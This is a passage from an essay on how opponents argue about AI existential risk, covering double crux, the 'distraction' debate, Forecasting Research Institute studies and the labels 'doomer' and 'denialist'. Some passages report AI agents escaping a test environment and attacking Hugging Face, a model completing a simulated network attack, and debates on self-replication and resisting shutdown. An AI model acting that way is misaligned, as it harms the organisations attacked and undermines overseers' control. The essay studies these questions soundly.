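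A reader of his post looked up that experiment and found that the researchers had given the cheap models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints. Searching a whole program for a flaw is much harder. The reader also noticed that Newport had counted the experiment twice, because the head of Hugging Face had only been quoting it.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, called Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models". According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the test doesn't show what Mythos would do against a well-protected company.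 But the claim that Mythos was unusually capable wasn't hype by the definition Owen accepted.

Sceptics also pointed out, as Epoch AI reports in a review of the public evidence, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of security benchmarks, yet no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. The benchmarks show that Mythos wasn't unique, but both models could still be dangerous. The lack of a catastrophe is better evidence for the sceptics, at least against the fear that releasing such a model leads to disaster within weeks.

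For claims about the future, Owen and Marta need a forecast. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, turned a dispute of this kind into a bet. They listed ten tasks and appointed judges. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. On money alone, Brundage should accept these terms only if he thinks AI has at least a 91 per cent chance of succeeding (20,000 / 22,000). Marcus could think he has an 80 per cent chance of losing and still have made a good bet, so we need to know the odds as well as the result to judge either man's forecast.

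Owen may also suspect that companies exaggerate to sell their products. LeCun made a similar charge in a May 2026 interview about warnings that AI will destroy jobs, telling people not to listen to chief executives, who have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful (Fortune, 2026). He also said in the interview, published as Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that nothing distinguishes AI qualitatively from earlier technological revolutions. Either claim could be true without the other. Economists can check the claim about technological revolutions by looking at employment, while checking the claim about executives requires the kind of evidence that people used to judge Amodei's sincerity.

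### Why shared cruxes are rare

One critic of double crux argues that most opinions on hard questions rest on many considerations, and that people can lose any one of them without changing their minds. Suppose Owen starts with even odds of a catastrophe and has five independent reasons for doubt, each of which halves the odds. That leaves him at 1 to 32, or about 3 per cent. If Marta refutes one of his reasons, his estimate rises to about 6 per cent. She has to refute two to get it above 10 per cent.

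The structure of the AI dispute makes this worse. Each step in the usual case for catastrophe is a crux for anyone who relies on that case, but a sceptic may doubt several steps at once. Marta may convince Owen that an AI would resist being switched off, but his view of the risk will hardly change if he still thinks people could easily overpower it.

The critic prefers the way good philosophers argue. Each person names the considerations that most influence their view, starting with those most likely to change somebody's mind. They stop when reading would teach them more than talking. A CFAR instructor who had spent a year improving double crux agreed with much of this. They had seen the technique settle disagreements completely, mostly among colleagues who knew it well, but thought most of its value came from simple habits such as asking what would change your own mind.

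People who search only their own beliefs for a crux can also forget to look anything up. A reader of Sabien's text compared some users of the technique to people with no medical training who debate whether a surgeon is cutting correctly without ever opening a book on surgery. Owen and Marta might learn more about Mythos from the test reports than from hours of discussion.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

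The charge that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes began partly as an accusation about motives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said the talk helped technology companies. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks are not constructive, whereas serious discussion of "actual risks" is. Calling the other risks "actual" assumes that extinction isn't a real possibility, which is the question in dispute.

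The charge doesn't require bad motives. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned against letting apocalyptic fears distract policymakers, but accepted that catastrophic risks cannot be ruled out.

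Swoboda and colleagues restated the argument so that they could test each part:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.
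3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. |
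| Executives dominate policy debates | They are prominent, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. |
| Companies turn discussion to the future | There is little sign of it. Google took an image generator offline because its pictures were biased and inaccurate. |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

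They also doubt the second premise, because concern about one danger may increase concern about another. They concede that there may be some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data, for example, may help with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction. They conclude that the argument "lacks empirical support".

Their examples show that politicians haven't forgotten present harms, but they don't show how many more bills those politicians would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. They also deal only briefly with the simplest version of the argument. In the magazine *Noema*, Blake Richards and three colleagues wrote that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Talk of extinction could therefore distract from present harms even if every executive behaved well.

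A writer worried about extinction replied that nobody says that discussing police incompetence distracts from police corruption. If stories about one attract readers, newspapers will probably print more about both and less about something unrelated. The writer therefore suspected that the dispute was really about status, because accepting that AI could kill everyone means admitting that Yudkowsky was right and Gebru was wrong, which affects how much credit each of them gets on every other subject.

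This is itself a claim about motives, although the writer argued against the distraction charge first and offered the explanation only as something to consider. A commenter gave a simpler explanation, which is that critics call the risk a distraction because they don't believe in it. A police reformer who keeps reading that demons have possessed the police will say that this distracts from corruption because she doesn't believe in demons, whatever she thinks of the people who do. Nobody seems to have tested the status theory, but researchers could do so by showing critics the same warning about extinction, signed either by one of their political allies or by an opponent, and asking whether it was a distraction.

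Another writer, who works on AI governance and is closer to the worried than to their critics, looked at where public attention had gone by the end of 2023, after extinction had been constantly in the news that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $0.57 million over five years in its 2021 grant. There was also some evidence the other way, since three of the four roundtables on risks at the British government's AI Safety Summit covered subjects related to existential risk.

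The writer also used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organizations. Ten of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily Bender seemed to rise, while interest in copyright and AI ethics seemed to fall. But the calculation assumed that nothing it left out affected both interest in existential risk and interest in the other topics, which the writer admitted wasn't true. ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything about AI at the time, so comparing the periods before and after that spring can't show whether one affected the other.

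An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who reads about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered online experiments from the first half of 2024 in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they sounded alike.

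Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much impact they would have. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms. The adjusted *p* is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses.

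| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

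If talk of extinction distracted people, the changes should be negative, but six of the seven are positive. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. It didn't recur in the larger June experiment, so it may well have been chance, though half the May participants were British and all the June participants were American.

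The paper's title is stronger than these numbers justify. Hoes and Gilardi repeat its claim in their introduction and discussion, but in the results they claim only to have found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Still, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly found that talk of extinction had failed to mobilize the public for long, while concern rose when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. A message that moves people so little seems unlikely to make them forget the harms they already care about.

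But a survey participant can rate two dangers as equally serious, while a senator has limited time and can't spend the same afternoon on both. The House of Lords was worried about policymakers, whom Hoes and Gilardi didn't study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

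They did not study newsrooms either. Many reporters cover a fixed subject, so a story about extinction may replace another story about technology. But newspapers can also add reporters to a subject, as they did for Ukraine when Russia invaded. Researchers could count articles about biased software before and after Coxon's resignation, and compare newspapers that covered the resignation heavily with those that hardly mentioned it. They could do the same with committee hearings and grants. This would also help test a newer version of the charge. Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute argues that policymakers who believe AI will transform the world are overlooking a dangerous financial bubble.

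Even good data might not end the quarrel, because people's positions seldom depend on whether distraction occurs. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is imaginary will object to discussing it even if the discussion takes no attention away from present harms, while someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent will accept a good deal of distraction to reduce it. The writer who collected the attention data concluded that the debate about distraction was itself a distraction, and that people should argue about the size of the risks instead. That is mostly right, but someone who takes both kinds of harm seriously and must divide one budget between them still needs to know how far attention to one reduces attention to the other.

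### When to leave the object level

Testing a model can't settle disputes about trust or power. Newport would "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim about their own models until someone independent has verified it. That rule is sensible if the people who follow it also accept the verification when it comes. Disputes about power are about who should decide, which no forecast can settle. Owen and Marta might agree that a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether a private company may impose that risk on everyone else.

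Answering every bad argument also takes too long. Anyone can type "just hype" in a few seconds, but Epoch AI had to go through all the public evidence on Mythos it could find to answer one version of that claim. Sabien accepts that double crux is the wrong tool when time is short, the issue is unimportant or relations are strained. CFAR warns that an angry person may hear a request to discuss the reasons for their beliefs as a trap, and recommends asking with real curiosity what they see that you don't. People can answer the best version of an argument once and refer others to that answer. If they don't have time even for this, saying so is more honest than dismissing the argument by guessing at its author's motives.

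A more serious objection is that technical discussion can favour one side. AI companies have the data, the models and most of the people who understand them. A worker who has lost her job to a program may have a just complaint that she can't phrase as a forecast. A company can also keep asking for better evidence while it goes on building, since it loses nothing by the delay. Its critics can reasonably insist on helping to choose what the tests measure, and on agreeing in advance what will happen if the evidence is still missing by a certain date.

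A speaker is right to leave the object level when a claim rests on someone's word, when the decision is about who should have power, or when an opponent keeps repeating a misquotation after several corrections. The speaker should announce the change and say where the original question stands. Marta might tell Owen that she can't fault his argument about network security, but now wants to ask whether the company should be the only one to test its model. She might add that its habit of dropping pledges counts against this. Owen can then defend the company's record, or agree that it needs outside testers, without taking back anything he said about the network.

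## What opponents find when they study their disagreement together

Owen and Marta looked for a shared crux on their own. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people to spend eight weeks on a similar search. Half thought AI had a serious chance of destroying humanity by 2100, and half thought it had almost none. By the end they disagreed nearly as much as before, but they understood much better why.

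FRI used a method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents run a study together. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance what evidence would move them towards the other's view. A neutral umpire often enforces the rules. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to the usual quarrel in journals, where critics attack, authors reply and nobody admits to an error. In 2001 he published such a study with Ralph Hertwig, who disputed his account of why people rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller" alone, though it cannot be. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter. The experiments tested predictions both men had made beforehand, but the two still interpreted some results differently.

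### Eight weeks of argument

FRI had run a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a second attempt, designed partly to test that explanation.

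FRI invited 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. FRI began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. FRI looked for cooperative people on both sides.

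The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most of them questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant met an opponent on a video call. They summarized each other's views, a mild form of the Ideological Turing Test, and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

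| Group | Median risk by 2100, before | Median, after | Range, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

These are forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, which FRI defined narrowly as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, there are fewer than a million people or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. A world in which AI ruled billions of people wouldn't count. But the definition explains only part of the gap. When FRI asked instead about AI killing more than 60 per cent of people within five years, the medians were 32 per cent and 1 per cent.

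The sceptics had little to do with even the small drop in the worried group's forecasts. Six of the worried lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

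The two sides seem to have understood each other's arguments. When FRI asked everyone at the end for the best three arguments on each side, the lists largely matched. Like the sceptics themselves, the worried participants wrote that killing everyone is very hard and that the case for catastrophe is mostly theoretical. The sceptics, giving the case for worry, wrote that nobody knows how to align powerful AI and that companies have reasons to be careless. One sceptic, arguing the worried side's case, complained of his own side's "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence.

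This was easier than a real Ideological Turing Test, because the researchers themselves compared the lists instead of asking each side to spot the impostors. Some participants also said their opponents misunderstood them. But people who can list the other side's main arguments after dozens of hours are not ignorant of them, so Alexander's explanation doesn't fit this group.

Bias is harder to rule out. Rosenberg and colleagues mention that people may reason towards conclusions they want, and both groups could have done so. But the results give no reason to suspect one group more than the other. The researchers also found ordinary differences of opinion that would leave the groups disagreeing even if everyone reasoned well.

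### What would change their minds

The participants and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising cruxes, participants estimated how likely each event was to happen by 2030 and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, all outside the laboratory. The median worried participant thought this 25 per cent likely, and the median sceptic 1 per cent. FRI paired every sceptic with every worried participant, and for 49 of the 121 pairs this question would reduce their disagreement most.

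Here are the forecasts of one fairly typical pair, under the aliases that FRI gave them.

| Participant | Chance that the answer is yes | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, worried | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake are now 22.7 percentage points apart. If the answer is yes, Yael becomes more worried while Blake's view hardly changes, and the gap grows to about 30.3 points. If the answer is no, the gap shrinks to about 19.2. FRI combined their two forecasts into a 22 per cent chance of yes, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. On average, learning the answer would bring them about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5 per cent.

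Someone with a very low estimate can't expect to change it much. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't also think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that he will later put it at 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of 1 per cent already amounts to 0.1 per cent. Seven years of evidence can also resolve only some of the uncertainty about the following seventy. And Blake was unusually unmoved. If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

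Many popular subjects of argument turned out not to be cruxes. The groups differed most over whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release by 2030, which the median worried participant thought 80 per cent likely and the median sceptic 10 per cent. Yet neither the answer to that question nor faster US economic growth would change the median forecast of catastrophe in either group.

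The groups also trusted different people. FRI asked participants how their estimates of the risk would change if, by 2030, at least three of five named AI safety researchers said they had halved their own. The median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters became worried. People can reasonably treat a trusted expert's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but when each side trusts its own experts, testimony that persuades one side can widen the disagreement.

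The short-term questions run until 2030, so it is too early to judge most of the forecasts. In 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. This is relevant to the best shared crux because agents that break out of a test environment have evaded at least some control, but it doesn't show that they could copy themselves, support themselves and survive attempts to shut them down. People might also disagree about whether the criteria had been met. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether the criteria required only that surviving copies of a model start new ones, or that the model break into secured computing centres, which would be much harder.

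In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Both groups were too cautious, especially the superforecasters, which is a reason to give their views on the pace of AI less weight. It is a weaker reason to discount their views on extinction. In the later study, the median sceptic gave a higher probability than the median worried participant to AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and wouldn't have become more worried if it did.

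### Slow change or sudden change

The groups agreed about more than one would guess from their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental tasks. But when FRI asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 among the worried and 2450 among the sceptics.

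FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Period | Worried, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100 because each figure is a separate median. Over a thousand years, the worried put the chance of at least one of these outcomes at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30. They agree partly because the question is broader, covering a miserable population as well as extinction. Still, these sceptics don't think AI is harmless, and much of their dispute with the worried is about how soon the danger will come.

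The skeptics expected slow change because most past change has been slow. They argued that new technology takes time to build and adopt, that people respond to danger, and that an AI would have to go through many steps before it could kill everyone. Those who were worried compared the arrival of AI with the arrival of humans, which was followed by the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

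Each side also thought that the other's conclusion depended on a long series of events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires five independent failures, each with a probability of one half. The risk is then about 3 per cent. But if survival requires five independent successes, each with the same probability, the chance of survival is about 3 per cent. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so to decide which description is right, people have to ask what happens if nobody intervenes, and whether one failure makes the next more likely.

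Agreement about policy may be easier. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of people dying calls for the same response as a 25 per cent chance, because both are "too damn high". The median sceptic put the chance of such a disaster at 1 per cent. So two people can disagree widely about the odds and still support the same precautions, though probably not ones that sacrifice as much as a worldwide ban would.

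The numbers are fragile. FRI asked about two incidents before 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The worried group's median risk of catastrophe in that case was 37 per cent when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17 per cent when they spent an hour. They had apparently changed their minds about whether such incidents would be a bad sign or a useful warning. The researchers also had to discard thirteen forecasts that contradicted one another.

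The participants weren't typical opponents either. FRI chose them partly for their willingness to cooperate, paid them and provided moderators, who stepped in a few times when discussions became combative. Even so, three of the 11 worried participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics. We can't conclude that Yudkowsky and LeCun would behave as well, or that anyone would do this unpaid. But these participants listened to each other and the gap between their views hardly closed, so rudeness can't be the main reason for the gap.

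### Are sceptics just uninformed?

FRI's sceptics had read the arguments, but many AI experts haven't. Field's survey found two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster tend to think that future AI won't have goals of its own, that we can always turn it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and control. They also know more of the vocabulary of AI safety, which seems to support the view that sceptics would worry if they knew more.

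"Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew the term fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

But safety researchers made up 9 per cent of the sample, and only 23 per cent of the sample knew "scalable oversight" fairly well. So up to two in five of those who knew the term may have been safety researchers. They learn such terms in their jobs, and many presumably chose those jobs because they were already worried. Most of them also came from the Cambridge fellowship on which Field carried out the survey. Comparing the academics with one another would be more revealing.

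The overall link is also weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Only 21 per cent of the sample knew the term well or fairly well, yet 51 per cent expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation and control drives. Many experts must therefore accept something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term well.

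The most worried respondents also had gaps in their knowledge. They were slightly less familiar with standard ideas in machine learning, so a sceptic could say that they would relax if they understood how the systems work. Neither side can win the argument just by showing that the other is unfamiliar with some of the concepts.

Field also randomly assigned respondents to read a passage by Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed, and he couldn't detect a difference between the effects of the readings. The test was weak, because a passage takes only a few minutes to read and only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text. But FRI had its sceptics study the subject for far longer, and their median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Information alone therefore seems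 unlikely to make careful sceptics worried, though it might well change the minds of experts who have never thought about the subject.

### Arguments taken from a podcast

An observer can also compare opponents who have never met. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to analyse interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. Two models separately broke each guest's reasoning into premises, and a third merged the results. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where they conflicted. On existential risk, they found 7,526 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions.

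Koçak and colleagues were most interested in root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments about existential risk and how often it caused a root disagreement. Definitions account for the rest.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
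| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about how gradually AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from its failures. LeCun argued on the podcast that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks unwanted mail, and that new technology has always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and said that people would get no second chance after an existential disaster.

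This is evidence against the common accusation that the other side doesn't care whether people live or die, and it gives people something to investigate. But the models had to supply at least one unstated premise in 76 per cent of cases, and speakers left out values more often than any other kind of premise. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers, which helps, but they couldn't know what a guest privately thought. The podcast's guests also aren't a random sample of people with opinions about AI.

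Koçak and colleagues cite the FRI study as independent support for their conclusion that the dispute isn't mainly moral. That support is limited, because FRI asked how likely a catastrophe was. Someone who welcomed human extinction and someone who dreaded it could both answer 20 per cent. Values matter more when people discuss what to do about the risk. In the podcast debate about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a good relationship, values caused a third of the disagreements. Values made up a smaller share of the premises, but there were too few arguments for the difference to be statistically significant.

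### What two rival teams signed

Opponents can also look for what they already agree on. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and then rapidly transforming the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, the sceptics' standard text, came out the same month. That November, the two teams wrote an article together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

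Their joint article, in the version published by Asterisk, begins with their differences. *AI 2027* expects radical change within a decade, possibly including superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* expects gradual economic growth, like that brought by earlier inventions.

According to a published abstract, Kapoor and his co-authors nevertheless agree that AI will matter at least roughly as much as the internet, and that it could still be failing at routine tasks in 2029. They agree that alignment is unsolved, so safety can't depend only on how companies train their models. They want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, make developers more open about their work, and have independent auditors check that work. They also want governments to be able to track the industry and to prevent AI from improving itself without supervision. They also want useful AI to spread through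 the economy.

The teams had argued with each other before they wrote the joint text. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a critique by the *AI 2027* side, mentions three earlier debates between members of the two teams and thanks the other side for its effort in them. Each team therefore had a chance to correct misunderstandings before signing the joint text. Both teams could also keep their own forecasts. They didn't need to agree on a middle ground between the two views, which Narayanan and Kapoor have explained is hard to find.

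Most of the measures they agreed on make sense under either forecast. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion wants auditors to warn of it, and someone who doesn't may want the same auditors to catch ordinary failures. But only a few teams took part, and they had already shown that they could talk to each other, so we can't infer from their agreement how many other people on either side would sign.

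They also left some of the hardest questions open. In its critique, AI Futures Project disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that society can put off preparing for dangers that seem speculative or distant. It also denies that people can make an AI with the wrong goals safe by controlling it, while the sceptics think good controls could be enough. Neither team would let today's AI operate a power station, but they would disagree about whether that precaution would work against an AI far more capable than the people guarding it.

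## Insults, labels and the rules communities adopt

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams had debated three times before they wrote an article together. In autumn 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a much angrier exchange with Steven Pinker. The two men disagreed about AI and about what counts as a personal attack.

People use that phrase for insults, harsh criticism and charges of misconduct. An insult expresses contempt for a person and gives nobody a reason to change their mind about AI. Harsh criticism is about an argument. A critic who calls an argument confused may be right, and can show where it is confused. A charge of misconduct is a claim that someone did something wrong, such as inventing a quotation. It often hurts more than an insult, but it may be true, and other people may need to know about it.

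All of these can turn up in one short quarrel. In October 2026 Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who found the kill switch that slowed the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, mocked Shapira's debate show on X. In *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers “F**king Stupid”*, Shapira says that Hutchins posted a screenshot of one of Shapira's tweets with a line in quotation marks that Shapira had never written. Hutchins called it proof of "how deeply unserious these people are", refused an invitation to the show and blocked Shapira. Hutchins later called the idea of superintelligence stupid and said he doubted it was physically possible, and Shapira called him a clown.

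We learn nothing about AI from the insults "stupid" and "clown." Shapira's complaint about the quotation is a charge of misconduct, and anyone who finds the post can check it. Hutchins may have meant the quotation marks as mockery, as people on social media often do, but many readers would take them literally. Only his doubt about physics bears on the danger. To defend that doubt, he would have to name a physical limit and show that a machine would reach it before becoming much more capable than people.

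Alexander has received harsh criticism from his own side for arguing against a strategy he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), in which worried companies stop building advanced AI and worried employees resign even if their rivals carry on. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi finds many of his arguments poor by Alexander's own standards. But Zvi first summarizes Alexander's view in a way meant to pass the Ideological Turing Test. According to this summary, Alexander thinks that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's hope lies in futures without one, and that a campaign for unilateral stopping would make those futures more dangerous. Alexander can say which part of this summary is wrong, so the criticism is useful to him despite its unpleasant title.

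In one heading, Zvi goes further and calls building a thing that might kill everyone "Deontologically Evil", meaning wrong whatever good might come of it. This charge against the people who build it needs its own moral argument, and a reader could reject it while agreeing with everything else Zvi says about the strategy.

### What a label assumes

In the 2000s, internet forums about oil shortages used the word "doomer" for people who expected industrial society to collapse. In 2018 a popular cartoon gave the name to a gloomy young man who has stopped trying. The word still suggested someone who has given up when critics of AI safety adopted it, so it poorly describes people who campaign for treaties because they think a treaty could work. It also fits badly with Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which Pinker reports as between one in five and one in three,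 since those figures would make survival at least twice as likely as extinction.

"Doomer" can refer to a forecast, a temperament or a political movement, and speakers switch between these meanings without noticing. A cheerful person may put the risk at 30 per cent, and someone who puts it at 2 per cent may want a ban because they think even that is too high. A listener who hears "doomers want to ban AI" has to guess which people the speaker means.

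People use "denialist" for those who reject the evidence that the Holocaust happened, that HIV causes AIDS or that human activity is warming the climate. In each case the evidence is overwhelming, so the word implies that the other person is refusing to look at it. Anyone who calls a sceptic about superintelligence a denialist assumes that the evidence for the danger is equally strong. Even Yampolskiy, who likes the comparison with climate change, concedes that it isn't.

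Some people who worry about AI risk have adopted their critics' name for them, "doomer." Shapira calls his show Doom Debates, and in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* he welcomes listeners aboard the "Doom Train" and offers a "doomer" method of valuing the stock market.

Using the word ironically makes it somewhat less insulting but no less vague. He still labels the other side, since he says he documents how "AI doom denialists" argue.

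Others reject the label "doomer", wholly or in part, but may still take the subject very seriously. Alexander once wrote a post on why he was not as much of a doomer as some people. In 2023, Dean, a policy writer who used to work at the Hoover Institution, subtitled his essay "Or, Why I am Not a Doomer". He had been thinking about alignment for years, and he misses the time when it was only an intellectual exercise.

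Ball complains that journalists listen with awe to "boosters or doomers", who both proclaim AI's awesome power. He says journalists either ignore other critics or put them in the "sceptics box". Even a mild label like "sceptic" can therefore do harm if an editor uses it to decide whose argument to leave out.

A label doesn't always prevent a fair hearing. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal uses "doomer", at first in quotation marks and later without them, but he correctly reports that the doomers' argument doesn't require a malicious machine. A LessWrong commenter replied to the substance of *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, despite the label in its title. The article seemed to assume that people want to slow AI down so that institutions can improve. The commenter answered that most of those he hears from want time for technical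 work on alignment, which accumulates in a way that institution-building doesn't.

Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* calls rationalists "dorks" and describes the popular versions of their ideas as absurd. The number of worried people from that world gives the writer pause, but he adds that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine", where ERL stands for effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism. He insults the rationalists without treating the insult as evidence that AI is safe.

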